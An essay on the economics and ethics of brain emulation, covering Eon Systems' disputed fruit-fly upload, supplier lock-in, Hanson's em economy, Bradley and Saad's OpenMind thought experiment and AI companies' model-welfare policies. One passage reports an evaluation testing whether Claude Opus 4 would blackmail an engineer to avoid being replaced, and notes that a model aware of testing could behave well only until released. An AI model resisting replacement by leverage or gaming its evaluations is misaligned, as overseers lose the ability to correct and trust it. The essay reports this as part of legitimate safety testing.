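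Customer satisfaction would be poor evidence of quality too. The company would control the brain of the customer filling in the survey, so it could make her slightly more cheerful. Even if it did this for a good reason, such as easing her distress after the upload, its ratings could rise without any improvement in fidelity.

Commercial pressure could also improve the quality of emulations, because a poor emulation hurts the customer, whereas most of the harm from a chatbot that helps a scammer falls on strangers. People who pay for an emulation in the hope of surviving would care a great deal about fidelity, so a company that could prove its copies were better could charge much more for them.

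Animal experiments could provide some of that proof. Researchers could teach mice different routes through a maze, scan their brains and have each emulation run the maze. The company wouldn't know which mouse had learned which route. If its emulations chose the right routes far more often than chance, customers would have evidence that its method preserves memories in mice, but only weak evidence that it preserves human memory or personality.

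### Eon's uploaded fly

A company may make claims about a brain emulation before there are agreed tests for it. On 8 March, for example, Eon Systems' chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), called the start-up's simulated fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. The accompanying videos showed a fly walking, grooming itself and eating.

He didn't explain what the 91% measured. Human Progress reposted an announcement of 95% accuracy for an earlier version of the brain model without a body. Neither figure means much unless Eon says which behaviours it counted. If a real fly spent 91% of an experiment walking, a program that only walked would match it 91% of the time.

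Two days after Andregg's post, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained that the company had combined published models of a fly's brain, visual system and body. Philip Shiu, the lead author of the 2024 paper on the brain model, was on the Eon team, while other researchers had made the other two models. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passed sensory input from the simulated body to the brain model and commands back to the body. Eon acknowledged that this interval may be too long for some behaviours.

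Eon used the activity of a few neurons in the brain model to set the simulated fly's speed and direction or to start it grooming. These were among the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. Separate software, which had learned by imitating real flies, calculated how to move the legs. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each signal affected the movement.

Eon compared this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. It also admitted that the visual activity was "somewhat decorative", because it had little effect on the fly's behavior. The model left out most learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

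The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the body software could hide almost any fault in the brain model. Even random signals could produce convincing steps, because the body software could already generate walking movements. The simulated world was also so simple that the fly may have had only one sensible action at each moment. The foundation wants Eon to show that activity inside the model matches activity in living flies, including when they aren't performing a task.

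Eon could easily test part of this criticism by shuffling the connections in the brain model and running the same body in the same world. If the fly still found food and groomed itself at the right times, the wiring would have contributed little. If it wandered at random, Eon would have much better evidence that the wiring mattered.

The foundation isn't neutral, since it is developing its own Brain Emulation Challenge. But outside scientists also criticised the claim in a Verge article, which TechYes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) reprints. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, said Eon still hadn't explained the 91% figure and should compare the simulated fly with real flies using clear measures. Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal wanted enough detail for other scientists to reproduce the work.

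Andregg stood by his claim. He called the fly a minimum viable product, the start-up term for the simplest version worth showing to customers, and said that uploading has "different levels". He had mentioned some limitations in his original posts, including that the fly couldn't form long-term memories. But if every partial model counts as an upload, the 2024 brain model was already an upload before Eon gave it a body.

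### Fundraising and scientific claims

Eon had a financial reason to make the fly sound impressive. The company was raising money to emulate mice and eventually humans, according to *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with Eon's co-founder. Bates told The Verge he understood that hype can help with fundraising, though he didn't find Eon's claim credible.

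The bold version also spread much more easily than the careful one. Marginal Revolution's *A Fly Has Been Uploaded* (2026), a post on a popular economics blog, repeated the claim and said it wasn't a simulation, though it added that Eon hadn't published the work. An investor who read only the headlines could easily have thought Eon had solved the problem for flies and needed money only to scale up.

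Eon bears only part of the harm that an exaggerated claim causes. It keeps all the money the claim attracts from investors, but if the claim later makes them distrust brain emulation, every other group in the field loses funding too. The Carboncopies Foundation fears this kind of backlash and says the field shouldn't risk its credibility for one company's investment round.

However, the episode doesn't prove that the need for money caused the exaggeration. Andregg may sincerely believe that the fly is an early kind of upload. University scientists exaggerate too. The 1989 announcement of cold fusion, which the foundation cites as one of its warnings, came from university chemists. Eon also published a frank list of its model's limitations within days, which a company trying to deceive investors would have had little reason to do.

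Eon calls itself a public benefit corporation, but it still made a claim that outsiders couldn't check. The company says it is drafting a framework for describing the fidelity of emulations. That could help if other scientists agree on it, but a company that writes the standard can choose one its own product meets. It would be better for independent laboratories to record the brain activity of real flies, keep some of the recordings secret and test every company's model against them.

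### Price tiers and lock-in

Linssen and Koene imagine the market if brain emulation succeeds. Companies would differ in how much biological detail their emulations include. Some customers would pay extra to run faster than real time, while others would pay for frequent backups or better protection from hackers.

Competition between companies could reduce the cost of a given level of fidelity, for instance by encouraging them to design better chips. But companies could also cut prices by leaving out details that customers can't check. Competition would work best if customers could see independent test results next to the price.

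A cheap brain emulation could leave somebody with a poor memory or a mental disorder that doesn't exist in nature, whereas a cheap ordinary product usually just does less or wears out sooner. Linssen and Koene worry that richer people would buy faster and more accurate emulations, use them to earn more in business, and become richer still. They suggest a legal minimum for fidelity, which would stop companies from selling the worst copies but could also make emulation too expensive for some people.

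Customers may also find it hard to leave a company. If an emulation depends on one company's special hardware, a rival may be unable to run it without changing the model and risking new errors. Suppose a rival charges $1,000 a month, but moving costs $60,000. Over five years, the move adds $1,000 a month, so the current company can charge almost $2,000 a month before leaving saves the customer money. She may stay even at a higher price if she fears the move will damage her memory.

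Linssen and Koene also warn that one company might dominate the market, which would raise prices and slow innovation. A law requiring companies to store emulations in a common format would make it easier to move emulations between companies. The law might also slow innovation a little, because a company with a better model would have to keep it compatible with everyone else's.

Their forecast is an argument about a product that doesn't exist, and they assume that emulation will work. There is more evidence for the worry about depending on one supplier, because some people already depend on companies for implanted devices.

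### When the supplier fails

Second Sight, a Californian company, made an implant called the Argus II for people blinded by a retinal disease. A camera on a pair of glasses sent images to a small computer, which sent signals to electrodes on the retina. Many users could make out shapes and movement, though they couldn't see normally. The device cost about $150,000, excluding surgery. More than 350 people received the company's retinal implants.

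Second Sight stopped making the implants in 2019 and nearly went out of business in 2020, as Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2022. Users could no longer count on the company for repairs or upgrades. When one man's external computer broke, he had to look for a replacement through other patients and doctors. Some users had a device in their eye that no longer worked and could complicate a medical scan.

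This could happen without anyone being greedy. The company had a small market and high costs, and it put its remaining money into a newer implant that might help more people. But its existing users couldn't switch to a competitor, because no other company could support the implants already in their eyes.

*Mind for Sale* (Cassinadri, 2025) describes another case like Second Sight's, a trial of electrical brain implants for depression sponsored by the device maker St. Jude Medical. When the trial ended, 44 patients wanted to keep their implants but had to pay for maintenance and any surgery themselves, and they risked losing the devices if they couldn't afford it. Cassinadri adds that no binding US rule guarantees patients access to a brain-computer interface after a trial.

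An emulation would depend on its supplier even more than a person with a retinal implant does. The person would survive if the implant failed, but the emulation would stop running if nobody paid for its computer. Unlike a dead patient, it could be restarted later from stored data, but only if somebody still had the right hardware and software and was willing to pay.

Customers could protect themselves by putting money into an independent trust before the scan. If the trust earned 3% a year after inflation, it would need about 33 times the annual running cost to keep the emulation going indefinitely. The trust would also need a copy of the software and the right to use it, since money alone wouldn't have repaired an Argus II after its maker stopped supporting it.

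### How far away this is

Brain emulation is still far from a commercial product. Scientists have had a wiring map of a worm with 302 neurons for nearly four decades, but nobody has produced a faithful emulation of the whole animal. According to MIT's McGovern Institute, hundreds of scientists took six years to map a fruit fly's brain, and researchers expect mapping a mouse's brain to take another 10 to 15 years. A wiring map alone doesn't show how the neurons change as the animal learns.

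The Asimov Press essay suggests that the first convincing mouse emulation could come in the 2030s, if scientists succeed with smaller animals, and a human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars. It adds that the human emulation could easily take another 20 to 50 years. In an interview summarised by TBPN Digest, Eon's co-founder said people would begin to move their minds to the cloud in 5 to 10 years. Eon would benefit if investors believed him, and its emulated fly is weak support for his forecast because it can't form long-term memories.

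Even if somebody could scan a human brain accurately, running the emulation would be expensive. A fairly detailed model might need about 3.2 petabytes of memory to hold the state of its synapses. An H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes, so the emulation would need 40,000 of them. At $2 an hour per chip, renting them would cost $80,000 an hour. If compression reduced the number of chips to 10,000, the cost would be $20,000 an hour.

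At $40,000 an hour, in the middle of this range, running one emulation continuously would cost about $350 million a year. If the price halved every two years, it would take about 27 years to reach $35,000 a year. These figures could be wrong by a large factor, because nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. In 2024 researchers simulated 86 billion much simpler neurons on 14,000 chips, and each second of activity took about two minutes to simulate.

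Forecasts of a mass market with several price tiers therefore assume that costs will fall enormously. Until they do, companies will be strongly tempted to save money. A company that cut the computation by 10% would save $35 million a year on each emulation, and might have no test to show what the customer had lost.

High costs would also affect who buys emulations. If an hour of a skilled person's work costs $200, an employer has no reason to pay $40,000 for an hour of work from an emulation that runs at roughly the same speed, and AI may be cheaper than either. The first customers would more likely be very rich people who want to survive or to keep a particular person alive. They could afford a high-fidelity emulation but would still need a way to tell whether they had received one.

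## How companies would treat emulated minds

When a person buys an emulation of her own brain, the company has some reason to treat the copy well, because the customer is also the person who was copied. That reason disappears when the customer is an employer who rents the copy to process insurance claims and cares about the claims, even though the copy may have moral status.

An emulation would have fewer defences than even a badly treated human worker. Its owner could copy it, speed it up, edit its memories, pause it for a year or delete it. It couldn't leave, because it would exist only on a computer somebody else controls. Unless somebody makes mistreatment expensive, the owner's share of the harm, s, is zero.

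### Hanson's economy of copies

In *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), the economist Robin Hanson works out what competition might do to such workers, whom he calls "ems". He assumes that cheap brain emulation arrives before any other AI that can do most human jobs, and that nobody makes a special effort to change the outcome. The first assumption looks weaker now than it did in 2016, since language models already do paid work and nobody has emulated even a mouse. His argument has four steps:

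1. Human wages can stay well above the cost of living because it takes about two decades to raise and train another worker.
2. An owner can copy a trained em as easily as other software. As long as ems earn more than they cost to run, somebody profits by making more of them.
3. The copies compete for the same jobs, so wages fall until they barely cover the running cost.
4. Employers can hire as many copies as they like of the best worker in each field, so the second-best has trouble finding work.

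Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for each job would fall to the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. Suppose hardware costs $5 an hour, training costs $1 million, and each copy works 10,000 hours. Training adds $100 an hour to the wage if there is one copy, but only 10 cents if there are 1,000. If attracting a competitor takes another 50 cents an hour, the wage falls from $105.50 to $5.60.

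Employers would also select emulated minds (ems) for character. If one em never asks for a day off and does 10% more work on the same hardware, employers will rent copies of that em, and ems who want time off will have few copies. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes the result as clans of ems, possibly billions or trillions in each, all copied from about 1,000 original brains. In Hanson's forecast, most ems are temporary copies that disappear after a short task.

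Wages could stay higher if ems cooperated. A passage from the book that appears on Econlib assumes that they haven't organised to avoid competing with each other. A comment on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, describes a contract that would have a similar effect to organising. A clan pays for an em's training in return for a fraction of its wages, so the em can't accept a job that pays only enough to live on.

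In a review of the book, Bayesian Investor (2016) asks whether wages would be 50% or 1% above subsistence. An em could spend a third of its income on something other than staying alive if wages were 50% above subsistence, but only about a hundredth if they were 1% above.

### Whether such lives would be worth living

Hanson thinks poor ems could still live fairly well. They needn't feel hunger, pain or sickness. Most of their jobs would be at least modestly challenging, because machines would do the dull work, and they could have excellent entertainment in their time off. Poverty would bring less shame if nearly everyone were poor.

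Ems who could no longer compete might retire comfortably by running more slowly, which costs less. An em that costs $5 an hour at full speed might cost half a cent an hour at one-thousandth of that speed. Its owner would still have to be willing to pay, perhaps because the promise of retirement keeps younger ems working.

Hanson also points out that nearly all animals, and nearly all humans until a few hundred years ago, lived near subsistence. The economist Bryan Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that this would hardly comfort parents who learned that their child would live that way.

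Caplan's stronger objection is that an em's owner decides whether it feels pain, and could threaten it with pain to make it work. Hanson argues that employers today hardly ever use pain, which suggests that it doesn't help much in skilled jobs. Caplan answers that employers avoid it because free workers would quit. His counterexample is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose scientists feared execution, couldn't leave, and quickly built a bomb.

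In a later Econlib exchange (2016), Hanson says he never claimed that ems wouldn't be slaves, only that there is no good reason to expect most of them to be. He compares ems to the few hundred most productive people alive today, whom nobody motivates with torture. Caplan thinks torture would make even these people more productive if they couldn't quit. He adds that threats backfire when owners misjudge what workers can do and punish good ones. But an owner of many identical copies would know quite accurately what to expect from each.

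The Soviet case is weak evidence, because the scientists also received privileges and honours, and many wanted to defend their country. Nobody knows how they would have worked without the threats. An owner of emulations could test the effect of threats by giving the same task to two copies and threatening only one. If the threatened copy did less work, the profit motive would protect emulations from such threats. If it did 5% more, competition could spread the use of threats, as it spreads child labour in Shleifer's account.

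### Loyal copies and edited ones

An owner who can choose which mind to copy may not need to threaten the copies. In a 2010 paper, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman argued that competition would favour groups of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. An emulation that works for a long time gets tired and eventually becomes less mentally flexible. The owner can save money by storing it when it is rested and trained, running a copy for a day, deleting that copy and starting again from the stored version. A copy that fears deletion would resist this, but one that cares only about the group's success might not.

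Standardised copies would also be easier to trust. An employer can't be sure whether a new accountant would take a bribe. The owner of an emulated accountant could offer fake bribes to 1,000 copies, then sell other copies from the same saved version. The results would be a good guide to how those copies would behave, at least until their experiences changed them.

Caplan likewise expects owners to copy humble workaholics with little personal life. He thinks this undermines much of Hanson's forecast, because Hanson fills in the details of em society by assuming that ems behave like ordinary people.

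Owners might go further and edit the copies. One commenter on Overcoming Bias suggests removing love, hate and sexual urges and rewarding work with simulated dopamine. Another reader replies that such feelings are useful at work. Whatever allows someone to love a spouse may also attach her to her colleagues and firm, so removing it could damage skills the employer pays for. Hanson similarly told a critic that nobody knows of a "self-awareness" part of the brain that an engineer could cut out without breaking the rest.

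If emulations are as hard to edit as Hanson thinks, they will stay much like people and have much the same moral claims. If they are easy to edit, companies will have little reason to keep an emulation faithful to the person whose brain they scanned. Each profitable change would make it less like that person, until the company was selling a custom-made AI with some brain-like parts.

The moral problem might remain even then, because editing could remove an emulation's tendency to complain without removing its capacity to suffer. The owner would see the same rise in output whether or not the emulation could still suffer.

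### Ten ways to wrong an emulation

Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that even a company trying to make its product safe could treat it terribly. They imagine a company called OpenMind, which in 2080 builds an emulation named Emma by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She needs millions of years of simulated experience to become coherent. OpenMind then tests whether she would harm people. When she makes a bad choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again.

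OpenMind also learns how to get the most work out of her. For office tasks, it keeps resetting her to a state in which she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice vacation.

Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs such a company could commit: wrongful creation, destruction, infliction of suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting (holding back her abilities) and disenfranchisement (denying her a say in the rules she lives under).

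OpenMind routinely deletes many copies of Emma during development. If each copy is a person, each deletion kills someone. OpenMind might plead self-defence, but many of the copies are too confused to threaten anyone, and the company created whatever danger they pose. It could keep backups instead, but then it would have to decide when to make them and how to ensure that nobody eventually destroys them.

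To test Emma reliably, OpenMind has to deceive her. If she knows she is in a test, she can behave well until the company releases her. OpenMind might, for instance, make her think she has escaped into the real world. Developers already test language models in a similar way. In 2025 Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and let it discover that another system would soon replace it, to see whether it would blackmail an engineer. Such tests protect people, so a developer can't simply stop them out of concern for the model.

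Exploitation is the wrong most closely tied to profit. Emma works without pay and can't look for another job. She may say she loves filing taxes, but OpenMind shaped that attitude by removing other attitudes. Bradley and Saad think paying her would be better than nothing, but hardly fair while she has no real chance to refuse. They also expect OpenMind to resist paying her fairly, because it wants cheap labour.

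They point out that an emulation would cost vastly more to develop than to run, so a developer could profit by renting out many copies. Suppose development costs $10 billion, and each copy costs $5 an hour to run and rents for $15 an hour. A million copies working day and night would recover the development cost in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Letting every copy rest for eight hours a day would halve the profit, because the company would lose the rent for those hours and still pay for the computers. Resetting tired copies to a rested state would avoid that loss.

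OpenMind could try to make up for the harm by giving Emma a lot of pleasure. Bradley and Saad reply that this doesn't erase a wrong, and that competition would discourage it anyway. Similarly, farmers could give every cow a happy life before slaughter, but many people prefer cheaper meat.

OpenMind might also argue that less ethical rivals would treat emulations even worse if they developed them first. Bradley and Saad reply that companies create the race they fear when they act on this excuse. Their reply is a better argument for a common rule than for restraint by a single firm.

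Bradley and Saad designed Emma's story to illustrate all ten wrongs, not to forecast what will happen, and they don't claim that treating such systems ethically is impossible. Their argument also doesn't require certainty that emulations are conscious. If there were a 1% chance that emulations matter as much as people, mistreating a million of them would be as bad, on average, as mistreating 10,000 people.

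### Who would protect an emulation

The philosopher Anders Sandberg recommends caution while it remains unclear whether emulations are conscious. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat virtual animals. Sandberg told Gizmodo that it may be best to assume that an emulation could have the same mental processes as its original. Under that assumption, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail.

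Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports suggestions that researchers give emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave out the systems that produce pain. Bradley and Saad warn that disabling pain could impair an emulation's ability to function, so a company might have to accept a worse product.

Sandberg also expects that flawed early scans could produce brain-damaged human emulations, and he thinks people would have a duty to care for them. A company would then have to pay to run each failed prototype for years. Deletion troubles him less when there is a recent backup, because the emulation loses only the memories it has formed since the backup. He also wants emulated people to have strict privacy, and to either own the hardware they run on or have it legally protected, because it is in a sense their body.

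Somebody would have to enforce these protections. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) argues that the safety of emulations depends more on institutions than on individual virtue. He imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with a device in its body that lets one man change its mood and intelligence, or kill it, at the press of a button.

Balthasar could accept the offer if everyone always acted justly, but accepting would be wrong if people enjoyed cruelty. Real people are mostly self-interested, so Chomanski thinks the answer depends on whether Balthasar has a selfish reason to protect the child. Companies that make emulations would be in Balthasar's position.

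Chomanski doubts that obvious safeguards such as licensing and inspection would work. Companies could gain influence over the agency that licenses them, and inspectors have interests of their own. He cites studies that found no effect of child-protection investigations on children's wellbeing, and society is likely to care far less about emulations than it does about children. He also notes that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes farm animals, rats and mice. The same exclusion could leave the emulated mouse that Eon Systems hopes to build without protection.

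He would rather let emulations spend part of their earnings on competing protection agencies. An agency that overlooked abuse would lose customers, and its rivals would have a reason to look for abused emulations and sign them up. Emulated animals can't sign contracts, so he suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep some of the damages.

This plan gives emulations a way out only if the law lets them earn money, make contracts and leave. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. If Hanson is right about wages, emulations will also have little money to spend on protection. If owners copy only docile workers, those emulations will be the least likely to buy it.

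If a mistreated emulation moves to a better host, its old owner could secretly keep a copy and continue to mistreat it. The agency would then have to find and rescue the copy too.

Bradley and Saad suggest a tax that doesn't require emulations to act for themselves. Officials would score how strongly a system shows signs of moral status and how badly its owner would be wronging it if it had that status, then multiply the two scores by a maximum tax rate. If an emulation scored 0.5 and 0.4 and the maximum rate were $10 an hour, its owner would pay 0.5 × 0.4 × $10 = $2 an hour. This raises s above zero without requiring proof that the emulation is conscious. However, the owner could lower the tax by training the emulation to hide signs of distress.

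### What a company gains by denying or suggesting consciousness

A company that rents out emulated workers would prefer the public to see them as software, because if they are conscious, it may owe them rest, pay and continued existence. A company that sells emulations to people who hope to survive death needs customers to believe that emulations are conscious, since few people would pay millions for an unconscious imitation of themselves.

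The same company could tell a family that their grandmother lives on as an emulation, and tell an employer that a copy made in the same way is only a program. A regulator could require the company to give every customer the same account of consciousness. A company that sells survival would then lose money by denying that its emulations are conscious.

AI companies already have incentives both to suggest that their products have feelings and to deny it. Replika has advertised its chatbot as "the AI companion who cares", which implies that it has feelings without stating it. In 2022, when Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, Google called his claims unfounded and later fired him. Google had an obvious interest in denying that LaMDA was sentient, but the episode doesn't show that it was hiding a conscious machine. Lemoine's evidence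 was weak because it was mostly what the model had written, and Google said he had broken its confidentiality rules.

Bradley and Saad point out that OpenMind has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering rather than the suffering itself. Training a model not to say it is in pain is much cheaper than finding out whether it is. The maker of a companion app can just as easily train its model to say it missed the user. In both cases, the model's words are poor evidence of what it feels, if it feels anything.

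### What AI companies have done about model welfare

Anthropic has done the most public work on model welfare, the study of whether AI models have interests and how to respect them. It announced a research programme in April 2025. Kyle Fish, its first model welfare researcher, told The New York Times he thought there was about a 15% chance that Claude or another current AI was conscious. This was a personal guess, since there is no accepted test for consciousness.

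In August 2025, Anthropic gave two Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users, after seeing what it called apparent distress in tests. The user could start another conversation immediately. In November, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them, though it didn't promise to do what they asked. In early 2026, the company kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it, and gave the model a newsletter.

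These measures cost Anthropic little. If a model takes up two terabytes and storage costs $25 per terabyte a month, keeping it costs $600 a year. Ending an abusive conversation even saves computing power. The measures are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would put a model's interests ahead of profit. They may still be sensible, because a precaution that costs almost nothing is worth taking even if it has only a small chance of helping anyone.

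Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out how the company wants the model to think and behave. It says that a wiser civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and it apologises to any models the company has already wronged. It also says Anthropic doesn't treat Claude's reports about its consciousness as evidence, because training influences them. The company has continued to train and sell Claude in the same competitive market.

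Other companies have focused on what their models appear to be. In June 2025, Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, wrote that the company didn't want to give ChatGPT an invented life story or a fear of death, because this could confuse users and make them dependent.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, went further that August. He called the study of model welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous", and argued that companies should build AI that doesn't seem conscious. He worries that people will become attached to machines and campaign for their rights. The worry is reasonable, but his policy would also suit a company that wanted to avoid duties to its products. If every developer trained its models never to seem conscious, researchers would find it harder to notice if one were conscious.

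Some critics dismiss welfare research as marketing, because a product that might be conscious sounds more impressive than ordinary software. Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that takes the subject seriously, examined Claude Opus 4 before its release and warned that the model's statements about its own welfare depended heavily on how people asked. A model's answers in an interview before retirement may therefore reflect its training more than its wishes.

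A more expensive decision would be better evidence of a company's motives. Suppose its researchers found that a model consistently avoided work that many customers wanted done, such as reading abusive messages all day to moderate a website. The company could stop selling the model for that work, or it could train the aversion away and keep the revenue.

### How far the comparison with factory farming holds

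Factory farms own animals that can suffer, and they sell what the animals produce. The animals can't leave or sue, and buyers don't feel the harm. A farmer who gives hens more room has higher costs than his rivals, and many shoppers won't pay the difference.

Farming also shows how selecting animals for output can harm them. In a study published in 2014, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised chickens from a 1957 breed and a 2005 breed on the same feed. After 56 days, the older breed weighed about 0.9 kilograms and the newer one 4.2. Toby Knowles and colleagues reported in 2008 that about 28% of the British meat chickens they assessed walked poorly. Breeders didn't want lame birds, but fast growth earned them more than lameness cost them. An owner who copied only the most productive emulations could cause psychological damage in the same way.

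The comparison with farm animals is weaker in other respects. Much of the cruelty on farms saves space, but a pleasant virtual room would cost an emulation's owner hardly more than a bare one. Computing time would be the main expense, so owners would have more reason to overwork and delete emulations than to keep them in squalor. Misery may also harm an emulated engineer's work more than it harms a hen's egg laying, which gives Hanson's optimism some support.

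Emulations could also describe their suffering, and some would have living relatives to speak up for them. This would probably win them more sympathy than chickens get. But human slaves could speak too, and the law still treated them as property for centuries.

People sometimes vote for protections they don't pay for in shops. In 2016 nearly 78% of Massachusetts voters supported a ban on selling eggs from tightly confined hens, although most American eggs then came from caged birds. Such a law binds every seller equally, so companies that rent out emulations might accept a similar law to protect emulations.

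The vote came decades after cages became standard on American egg farms. Emulations could go through much more in a shorter time. In Bradley and Saad's story, one stage of Emma's testing lasts less than two years for OpenMind and about 10 million years for her.
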